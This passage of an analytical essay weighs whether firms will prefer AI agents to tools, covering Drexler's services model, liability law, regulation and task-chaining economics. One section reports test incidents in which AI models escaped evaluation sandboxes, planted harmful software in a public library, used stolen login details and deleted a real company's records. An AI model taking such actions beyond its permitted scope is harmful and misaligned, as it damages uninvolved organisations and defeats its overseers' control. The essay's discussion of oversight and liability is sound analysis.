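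The argument is strongest where the choices are few and large. A board that spends three days a year choosing between good strategies barely slows its company down, so removing it would save almost no time. But a lot of strategy consists of smaller choices that nobody thinks of as strategic. The clinic's agent might decide forty times a week which refusal to appeal, which patient to call first and which insurer to leave until later, and over a year these choices would amount to a policy towards each insurer. Nobody wants to pick from a list of options every time. A manager could set rules in advance and review the pattern every month, which keeps some control, but the agent would still be doing part of the strategy.

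Drexler thinks developers can train an AI adviser to predict what each option it offers a client would lead to, without rewarding it for getting the client to say yes. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose suggestions clients find most appealing.

### Can the parts add up to a planner?

The automated chief executive, which Carlsmith devised after a suggestion from Garfinkel, has four components that together meet Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. The forecaster models how actions lead to outcomes. The plan generator searches for plans that the forecaster rates highly, the legal checker adds a further criterion, and the task splitter carries out the chosen plan by assigning parts of it to other systems.

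Carlsmith stresses that the designers in his example set out to automate planning, and happened to use modules. Drexler worries more about planning that arises by accident, when services that nobody designed as a planner begin to act like one through their effects on each other. He wants researchers to study when this happens. He also writes that no bright line separates safe services from dangerous agents.

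Drexler would change the last step of the automated executive, so that the task splitter waits until a person has read three or four plans and chosen one. The system would then give advice. The parts are otherwise identical, so the difference between his picture and Carlsmith's depends on how much that person contributes. A chief executive who rejects a third of the plans for reasons the forecaster missed contributes something the system lacks. If the chief executive approves every plan, the review only adds delay, and Carlsmith doubts that it would then matter whether a human or a machine held the job.

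After several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that AI services would probably take over most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do them all. But he argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or the execution of another, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others they discussed. They disagree about how likely companies are to do it.

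Ngo also doubted that people could divide the work well. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on his other knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He objected to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify or at least understand, because systems that learn their own internal structure had repeatedly beaten ones with human-designed structures.

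If many modules do exist, something has to combine them for each new job. Ngo expected this overseer to need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to monitor complicated plans over long periods, which nearly describes an APS system. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, and that the main question would then be how well it competes with one that isn't built that way, but this is still unsettled.

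### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A large example of divided labour comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents searched for an answer. The group that found it had around 10,000 agents running at once.

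Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They set other agents to work on easier problems, including a related question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and shared these among the groups. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line.

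Some of this looks like Drexler's picture. The task had a clear end, people chose the targets and moved the resources, and an independent check came last. The people do not seem to have slowed the agents much, since they made a few large decisions while the agents made a vast number of small ones. Drexler expected strategy and tactics to divide in roughly this way.

The agents themselves fit his picture less well. All of them ran on the same general model, apart from updates during the run, so the division of labour came from instructions and from what the agents wrote to each other. OpenAI did not assemble thousands of components with separately tested skills. Ngo objected to people specifying the connections between modules, but within each group the agents seem to have worked out much of the cooperation themselves.

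The case is limited evidence about the wider economy. A computer can check a proof but can rarely check a business plan, and no customer was waiting for this proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars. It also reports that the work relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, so the agents had a good lead to follow. Nobody has published a comparison with a smaller team or with programs built specially for proving theorems, so we don't know whether using so many general agents was the cheapest way to find the proof. The case is also weak evidence about strategic awareness, because a search for a proof can succeed without any idea of who holds power over whom.

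### One learner instead of many tools

Even a good system of narrow services could lose its market to something broader. Ngo pointed out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks. If many AI services also need similar abilities, he argued, one quick learner may be cheaper than many separately trained services. Carlsmith later suggested this too. Ngo thought such a learner would no longer be a service in any useful sense.

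Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) is more sympathetic to Drexler. Alexander compared AI with machinery. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately. But he wondered about jobs with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense from many parts of life. Drexler's position is that a system with that kind of broad judgement can still be a service. Alexander was not sure, and he suspected that if services were less effective than agents, somebody would eventually feel pressure to build the agent. He wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

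The most useful version of this worry comes from Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report when it came out. He thought AI services were more likely than any other single scenario, because they extend existing trends while the alternatives need something new, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. He predicted that if researchers found one learning method that worked for everything, someone would use it to build a general agent, because the agent could bring large economic benefits that services had not yet captured.

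The last condition helps to explain Drexler's confidence. A company's incentive to build an agent depends on how much the agent would add to what the company already has. If a hospital's services already handle 95% of the work that an agent could do, the gains from the other 5% have to justify the agent's development cost and risks. If the services cover only 30% when a general agent arrives, most of the potential gain is still available. Drexler's argument is therefore weaker in any line of work where a general agent arrives before specialised services do.

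In the discussion of Shah's summary, another reader objected that a general learning method need not produce agents. A company could build the method into each of Drexler's services, improving them while keeping each one confined to its own job. This is also a fair reply to Ngo, whose argument supports general models better than it supports planners. The same is true of Bostrom's argument about the variety of tasks.

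### Drexler after language models

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology was now translating, summarising, answering medical questions and writing code. He thought his framework still held, because developers were adapting these models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions. A general model makes specialised systems cheap to produce, which he took as support for his prediction of a world of AI services.

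Other parts of his case had become weaker. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would make it needlessly complicated to build. He now wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument by showing how one system can hold a very broad range of abilities. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he expected people to develop them even though good services had made them less valuable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones, and he attributed the continued interest in single agents to things like habit and bragging rights.

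Drexler expected that the services people deal with directly would learn to interpret what someone wants, coordinate other models and come to act much like a general agent. They would differ internally, with parts that developers could more easily monitor, replace and correct. But Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller systems. If Drexler's forecast is right, customers may end up using something that meets Carlsmith's definition, and the two would disagree mainly about how safe it is.

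Drexler has held the same position since. In a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he described how "comprehensive specialization" transforms AI and claimed that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, from November 2025, he argued that people have mistaken expectations about AI because every earlier intelligence we know of came from biological evolution.

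The generalist in the June essay resembles the overseer that worried Ngo. A company could fill this coordinating role with a fixed workflow that sends each request to the right model, a manager who uses AI to draw up options, or a general model that decides for itself what to do next. Drexler's argument gives companies good reasons to keep the jobs below the coordinator narrow and easy to check, but much less reason to keep the coordinator from planning, especially when the work is too fast or too varied for a person to direct.

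## The argument that liability, law and public choice can shift the incentive

When a clinic chooses between a drafting tool and an agent, it considers the costs it bears, such as the clerk's wages and the software bill. If the agent loses a request and a patient waits a month for treatment, the patient may bear most of the harm. Courts, regulators and legislatures decide how much the clinic must pay for that harm. Governments can also subsidise some kinds of AI and forbid others. Someone could therefore accept much of Gwern Branwen's case that buyers will prefer agents and still think buyers would choose differently under different rules.

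### What the buyer pays for harm

Suppose that a system produces value worth *V* to its owner, costs *R* to run and costs *C* to check. With probability *p* it causes harm of size *H*, and the owner pays a share *s* of that harm. The system is then worth

*V* − *R* − *C* − (*p* × *s* × *H*)

to the owner, who buys the agent if this sum is larger for the agent than for the tool. The table uses invented figures for one insurance request, and the harm is harm to patients.

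| Per request | Drafting tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $20 | $20 |
| Running cost | $1 | $3 |
| Checking cost | $9 | $1 |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Size of the harm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worth to a clinic that pays 10% of the harm | $9.90 | $15 |
| Worth to a clinic that pays 100% of the harm | $9 | $6 |

The clinic buys the agent if it pays a tenth of the cost of the harm, and the tool if it pays more than two-thirds. Counting the patients' losses as well, the tool is better by $3 per request however the law divides the cost, so at 10% the clinic benefits from making the choice that is worse overall.

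Full liability does not always favour the tool, though. If the developer halved the agent's rate of harm, the agent would be worth $11 to a clinic that bore all the harm, which is again more than the tool would be worth. Liability mainly changes how much the clinic would pay for that improvement, which is $5 per request if it bears all the harm and 50 cents if it bears a tenth.

### Control as good business

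The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that failures already hurt firms enough to make them careful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They want regulation to address the risks that market forces don't.

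Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to approve every action. Like Branwen, they think this wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. They look to the methods engineers use for other complicated systems. A firm can audit an agent before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to the data it needs, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops. These measures reduce the chance of harm without adding much checking work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

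Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that removing people brings much advantage in most work. Chess programs beat people partly through speed, but few real jobs need superhuman speed. When a job does need it, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part and people control the rest. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people using simple software at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that estimates of what it cannot do will then be worthless. Both are forecasts, but the case for firms holding back depends on agents not becoming much better than supervised people.

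Their best evidence is the driverless car business. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open about its results, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, and it closed after a regulator took away its licence. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. They believe that safety caused much of this difference. Four companies (the other is Tesla) are a small sample, and the regulator's action against Cruise means that market forces alone did not produce the outcome. Waymo's cars also drive with nobody at the wheel, so the example suggests that customers and regulators reward safe agents, which is different from rewarding tools.

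Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms often get away with being careless. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies in the United States once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers were the ones harmed and could not easily judge the danger. This ended when regulation shifted the cost back to the companies. They concede that the same has not happened with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation systems do. Agents could follow the path of those older industries or of social media. If a clinic's agent wipes a database, it leaves evidence, but if it gradually stops pursuing difficult patients' claims, the victims may never learn that they have lost anything.

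### Break-ins during testing

Some victims may have had no dealings with the buyer or the seller. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

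Anthropic's fuller account in September added a fourth incident. An outside partner had built exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put harmful software into a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. It used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted some of its records. A third stopped when it identified its target as real.

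In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where the model is not told to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on.

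No customer had bought these agents for a job, so the incidents show little about how often a commercial agent would do harm. But the cost fell first on the organisations, which had no contract with Anthropic or its partner and gained nothing from the tests. An outsider in that position bears the whole cost unless the law or a voluntary payment shifts it.

The incidents are also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a badly behaved system will fail in minor settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and the incidents happened in tests that were supposed to be safe. On the other hand, Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four incidents, and this is the sort of ordinary engineering control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

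### What the rules say now

An injured stranger usually has to rely on tort law, which compensates for harm outside any contract. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether developers and the firms that use agents should be liable when an agent does something that neither could fully foresee. Carelessness is difficult for a claimant to prove, because Anthropic, its testing partner and any firm that later used the model could each blame someone else. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

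Under new European Union rules on defective products, member states are due to treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. The rules compensate only individuals, so a business whose records an agent had deleted could not claim under them.

Even a clear liability rule is useless if nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can find out which AI approved the connection. The paper proposes that agents act through companies owned by identifiable people, with a digital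 certificate for every legally recognised action. This would make owners pay for more of the harm. It might also increase demand for agents, since other firms would find it safer to sign contracts with them.

The EU AI Act deals with autonomy more directly. For uses that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, developers must design systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. An agent can comply without a person approving each action, but its owner has to spend more on supervision. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The duties were therefore not yet in force when firms bought their first agents.

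The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this obligation has important limits, and that incidents like OpenAI's could go unreported unless regulators interpret the obligation in light of its purpose.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen these incentives. If a firm pays the same premium whichever system it buys, it can ignore the risk of harm when choosing. *Insuring emerging risks (2025)* recommends premiums that depend on safety standards and certification, and compares them to the discounts that car insurers give careful drivers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including Great American and WR Berkley were asking US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A firm without cover has to pay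 for harm itself, but bankruptcy limits what it pays to what it owns.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes a way around that limit. If no company could pay for a catastrophe, courts could charge developers for the risk of one whenever their systems cause a smaller harm of a similar kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a one in a million chance of causing $10 billion of damage and a one in a hundred chance of a related small accident. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10,000. Charging the developer an extra $1 million for each small accident would, on average, make it pay for that risk in advance. But nobody has a reliable way of estimating these odds.

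Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, thinks it is worse that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, when society relies on those developers to find the dangers. Anthropic found its fourth incident among records that its first search had missed, and then searched about 481 million more. A company that expected to pay for whatever it found would have had reason to stop sooner. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, as well as liability.

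Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that American innovation has flourished where the law limits liability, as it does for rocket launches and Covid vaccines, and that software has mostly escaped liability claims. AI may change that. If it does not, the clinic in the table is much closer to 10% than to 100%.

### Raising the price of one combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worries most about AI systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. He wants governments to steer developers towards "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. His category is broader than Karnofsky's. It can include a driverless car, because the car is narrow, and a powerful general system that only answers questions, such as the non-agentic AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed.

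Under his plan, companies that make systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Each company involved could have to pay the full damages, and some executives could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Leaving out one of the three properties would therefore save developers money, even if customers wanted all three.

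Aguirre also wants hard limits on computing power. The initial limits would be 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output, including its training, and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. He thinks governments could enforce this because one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. But a fixed limit would restrict developers less as methods improved. In image recognition, the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do within the limit what had once taken nearly 100 times as much computation.

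He argues that the economy would lose surprisingly little. Narrow systems already outperform people at many tasks, and developers could combine several into larger systems that people can follow, as Drexler suggested. He concedes in his notes that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. A company could claim the lower liability for a product that only answers questions, and a customer could then connect the same model to its own billing software. Courts would have to decide which of them had built the agent.

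### Paying for a different direction

An AI agent can be a bad choice for the economy even if it never harms a stranger. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into AI that makes people's skills more valuable. They think the second kind is often easier to make. A stethoscope only has to help the doctor who uses it, but an automated system has to be nearly flawless before anyone can leave it unsupervised.

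Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms might still choose badly. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer depends on what they know. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mechanic earns $40 an hour but could earn $30 in another job, and that an AI system can do the work for $35. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating, but the economy spends $35 to free up labour worth $30 elsewhere. They cite evidence that firms do target such well-paid tasks for automation. Managers in conflict with a union may also want to depend less on its members. Developers have built their businesses on selling automation, and many regard machines that surpass people at everything as the field's highest goal.

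One remedy is government buying power, since governments shape health care and education, which make up about 18% and 6% of the US economy. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) also proposes research prizes and a tax code that treats hiring and training people more like buying software. These measures would change the value and cost terms in the buyer's calculation but not the harm term.

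The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, complains that the proposal never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) doubts that officials can predict a technology's effect on jobs well enough to steer it. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the evidence on where the money is going is anecdotal, and that AI that supports workers may be less profitable.

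Their distinction also differs from the one between tools and agents. They describe an imaginary system that tells an untrained person with a screwdriver how to repair an aircraft. It leaves every physical action to a human. They do not object to automation as such, but this system is not pro-worker by their definition because it makes a mechanic's training unnecessary. A subsidy for pro-worker AI would probably move some money from agents to assistants, but it would give developers little reason to keep planning out of the models behind those assistants.

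### Rivals who do not hold back

The main objection to all these proposals is that competitors will not wait. *The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* models the problem inside an economy. A firm that replaces workers keeps the savings, but the workers then spend less, which reduces every firm's sales. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of five firms can save $10 by automating, and that each time one does, all five lose $3 in sales. Each firm gains $7 by automating, whatever the others do, but if all five automate, each saves $10 and loses $15. An agreement to hold back would need to be enforced, because each firm would profit by breaking it.

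This is a strong argument against relying on individual firms to restrain themselves, and it supports rules that bind them all. After its incidents, Anthropic said it favours a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development, which is consistent with the view that slowing down works only if rivals do the same.

Countries are harder to bind. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the West must not slow its defensive abilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. Barnett and colleagues' comparison of nuclear power with nuclear weapons supports this worry, because the weapons had no substitute.

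Narayanan and Kapoor use the same comparison to reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they exclude military AI. They argue that countries did not race to build unsafe reactors because an accident mostly harms the country that allowed it, and that the same is true of careless uses of AI. This is convincing for hospitals and cars, but less so for an agent on the internet, since the software that Mythos 5 planted was available to anyone in the world who used that library.

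Governments have restricted some technologies that powerful buyers wanted. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, which most countries still do not have. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting them took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no such bottleneck, since rivals can match the leading models within months. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, but had to retreat after court rulings and a change of policy.

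Aguirre answers that advanced chips are the uranium of AI. Chips may well limit who can train the largest models, but turning an existing model into an agent takes little more than some software and a set of passwords, so limits on chips would do much less to control how firms use models that are already available. Rules on use can reach those firms, and competition is a weaker objection to such rules than it first appears. American hospitals compete mainly with each other, so none would lose patients under a rule that made them all pay for their agents' mistakes. But a company that sells software worldwide would lose customers to rivals in countries without the rule.

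## How the structure of a task decides whether an agent pays

When the clinic compared a drafting tool with an agent, each had one checking cost and one chance of error per insurance request. But a request takes several steps, and the clinic can have someone check the work after every step, only at the end, or at a few points in between. Where it places the checks affects both how much human time the job takes and how often it goes wrong. Two jobs that AI does equally well can therefore suit different systems.

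### Checking once instead of five times

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it while a person writes the instructions and checks the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the last. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks AI to draft a report and lets it fetch the data and run the analysis first.

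Suppose that AI gets step *i* right with probability *q*ᵢ, and that a person needs time *t* to instruct the AI and check the final step. If any step fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time for a chain of *n* steps is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

The product in the denominator is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If that chance is one half, the person checks two attempts on average.

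In an invented example, a job has five steps, each of which takes a person 10 minutes by hand, or 50 minutes in total. Checking AI's work takes 6 minutes, whether the person checks one step or the finished job, and AI redoes any work that fails. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time and a person checks every step, the job takes 5 × 6/0.95, or about 32 minutes of the person's time. If the person checks only the finished job, AI succeeds 77% of the time, so the job takes 6/0.77, or about 8 minutes. But if AI gets each step right only 60% of the time, it completes all five correctly about once in 13 attempts, and checking only the finished job takes about 77 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

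| AI success per step | By hand | Every step checked | One chain of five | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 min | 60 min | 192 min | 50 min, all by hand |
| 60% | 50 min | 50 min | 77 min | 43 min, two chains of two and one step by hand |
| 70% | 50 min | 43 min | 36 min | 30 min, a chain of two and a chain of three |
| 80% | 50 min | 38 min | 18 min | 18 min, one chain |
| 95% | 50 min | 32 min | 8 min | 8 min, one chain |

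As the AI improves, the cheapest plan leaves longer stretches of work unchecked. Demirer and colleagues show that this makes the gains from better AI uneven. In one of their examples, a job has an easy step and a hard one. The firm uses no AI until its quality reaches 0.5 on their scale, and then uses it only for the easy step. At about 0.92 the firm chains both steps, and the value of each further improvement jumps. A firm could therefore gain little from better models for some time and then reorganise the job all at once.

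The multiplication in the formula resembles Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. One bad component can ruin the whole product, so quality at one stage is worth more when the other stages are good. In a chain, raising one step from 80% to 90% adds ten percentage points to the chance of success if the other steps never fail, but only half a point if one of them fails 95% of the time.

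### A weak step in a strong chain

The model often implies that a firm should use AI even for steps that AI does badly. In the earlier job with 95% success per step, if AI gets the middle step right only half the time, that step takes 6/0.5 = 12 minutes with AI and 10 by hand. Considered on its own, the step should therefore go to a person.

Having a person do the middle step splits the chain in two, and the first two steps and the last two each need their own check. The two short chains take about 6.6 minutes each, and the manual step brings the total to about 23 minutes. If the AI does all five steps, the chain fails more often than it succeeds, but the expected human time is only 6/(0.95⁴ × 0.5), or about 15 minutes. The firm therefore saves time by giving the AI the middle step, even though people do that step better. Bringing the person back would save time only if the AI's success rate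 on the middle step fell below about 32%.

In Demirer and colleagues' example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. A chain still takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if the firm gives each step to a human or AI, whichever takes less time on that step in isolation.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs made of the same four steps, two that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the steps alternate, no chain is worth forming, and people do everything in 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24. An estimate of how much of a job AI could do can therefore mislead if it only counts the steps.

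This gives firms a reason to remove people that is separate from Gwern Branwen's argument about slow overseers. Even a person who is quick and does a step better than the AI may cost too much to involve, because the work has to stop, be handed over in a form that person can understand, and then start again.

### What the final check has to catch

The formula assumes that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that it could take longer, but argue that a chain is still worthwhile if the extra checking costs less than doing the added step separately. In the five-step job at 95%, the chain is cheaper than checking every step if a person can check the finished work in about 24 minutes. A clerk can probably check a finished insurance request that quickly, but an engineer may need longer to understand a large change to a program.

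The model also assumes that the person notices every failure. Suppose instead that a person catches nine errors in ten when checking each step, but only half of the failures when checking the finished report, because a wrong figure from the second step looks much like a right one. About 3% of finished jobs would contain an error with step-by-step checks, and about 13% with a chain. At $30 an hour, the chain saves about $12 of labour per job, so it pays only if a missed error costs the firm less than about $120.

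A firm must also be able to discard a failed attempt and start again. This is easy with a draft, a spreadsheet or a copy of some code, but impossible once an agent has emailed an insurer or paid a bill. In those cases, a step in the middle of a chain is a serious problem if it fails half the time.

The model takes the steps and their order as given, so a workflow that people fixed in advance can run as a chain just as well as an agent can. The model therefore explains why firms would want AI that runs for a long time without supervision, but not why they would want AI that plans.

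### Do chains appear in real work?

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They combined it with existing judgements of which tasks AI could speed up, and with Anthropic's data on which tasks people used Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order that people do them, so they asked a language model for a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, in which practitioners had written down the order themselves.

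The tasks that people did with AI tended to come one after another. The average run of these tasks was 1.45 tasks long in the occupational data and 1.16 steps long in the business data, both longer than in random reshufflings. When similar tasks appeared in several occupations, people were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. This estimate accounts for differences between kinds of occupation or activity.

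The evidence for the effect of order on the whole job is more mixed. In the business data, people used AI for a smaller share of the steps when the suitable steps were scattered, even when the processes compared had equal shares of suitable steps. In the occupational data, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues think the business data are better for this test because they give the real order of the steps. But to find where people used AI, the researchers had to match those steps to O*NET tasks, and only 4% of the steps then counted as done with AI.

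These tests are weak evidence for chains in the model's sense. An average run of 1.45 means that most runs were a single task. The tests also do not separate tasks that people left to AI from tasks they did with its help, so a person may have checked each of two neighbouring tasks. Neighbouring tasks could suit AI for another reason, such as using the same software. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The usage data date from early 2025, before agents that work for hours were common, so longer runs may have appeared since.

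### When a job is long enough to hand over

Giving work to an agent also takes effort. In the clinic, a clerk who wants to know one patient's policy number can ask an assistant in a few words, while an agent needs a goal, access to the right systems and some limits. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, build a model around this difference. Each system has a fixed cost per task, *f*, and a cost per step, *m*, so a task with *s* steps costs *f* + *m* × *s*. They assume that an agent has the higher fixed cost, because people must specify the job carefully and review the result, and the lower cost per step, because they no longer carry out each step. The agent is cheaper when the task has more steps than

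*s*\* = (*f* of agent − *f* of assistant) / (*m* of assistant − *m* of agent)

In the paper's illustration, the assistant costs 1 to start and 17 per step, and the agent costs 18 to start and 1 per step. The assistant is slightly cheaper for a one-step task, at 18 against 19, but for a ten-step task the assistant costs 171 and the agent costs 28.

Yang and colleagues tested this with data from Perplexity, which sells both an AI search product, Search, and an agent, Computer. One of the researchers, Jerry Ma, works at Perplexity. The team found 10,000 cases between February and May 2026 in which the same person sent nearly identical opening requests to both products and the agent did more than look up information. The agent worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, while Search worked for 33 seconds.

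The study estimates that the task would have taken a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with the agent. The estimated cost was 94% lower with the agent, and the cost per step was $0.16, compared with $2.05 for Search. The study gives no dollar figure for the fixed costs. If instructing and checking an agent took 10 minutes of a $45-an-hour employee's time, and asking Search took one minute, the break-even length *s*\* would be between three and four steps. A step is a single action by the software, such as editing a file, so by this estimate very little office work is too short for an agent.

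But the 269 minutes is an estimate. Yang and colleagues assigned each of the agent's actions the time they thought a skilled person would need, such as 5 minutes for a typed command and 15 for a new file. They assumed that supervising the agent always took 10 minutes. A person might finish the same task with far fewer actions. The finding that the agent saves more on longer tasks partly follows from this method, because the estimate of human time rises with every action the agent takes while the supervision time stays fixed.

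They did address some of these worries. A language model that saw the request but not the agent's actions estimated 227 minutes. The agent would still be cheaper on average if they had overstated the time per action by a factor of 16, or if supervision took more than four hours. The agent very likely saved something on these tasks, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The 10 minutes of supervision is the assumption I would doubt most.

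Users sent an average of 5.3 messages per session with the agent, compared with 2.8 with Search. In 38% of the agent sessions, the agent stopped to wait for the user, most often for approval. Judging by their next message, users were less often dissatisfied with the agent's work than with Search's, but an error they didn't notice would count as satisfaction.

An earlier study found that supervising AI could use up the whole gain from using it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on 16 realistic tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. People who used AI to help with the way they already worked became 24.3% more efficient. People who handed the work over to AI became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. Agents working alone were about 90% faster and cheaper than people, but they did worse work and sometimes made up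 data. Models have improved a great deal since, but the study shows how much the time people spend checking and fixing an agent's work can change the comparison.

Lower costs can also create demand for work that nobody did before. In a separate sample, 23% of requests to Perplexity's agent involved a work task that never appeared in the same users' requests to Search. Yang writes in a newsletter article about the study that agents let people attempt tasks that are "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify". People who started using the agent also sent about one more request a day to Search, the simpler product, than similar people who did not, so demand for agents and tools grew together.

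### Why the longest run is not the cheapest

In Yang and colleagues' model, doubling a task's length at most doubles its cost, because the agent never fails. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, instead assumes that the agent has a steady chance of going wrong (a "botec" is a back-of-the-envelope calculation). Its success rate therefore halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. If that length is ten hours of human work, the agent needs an average of two attempts for a ten-hour task, four for a 20-hour task and 256 for an 80-hour task. A person's cost rises only in proportion to the hours, so at some length the person becomes cheaper.

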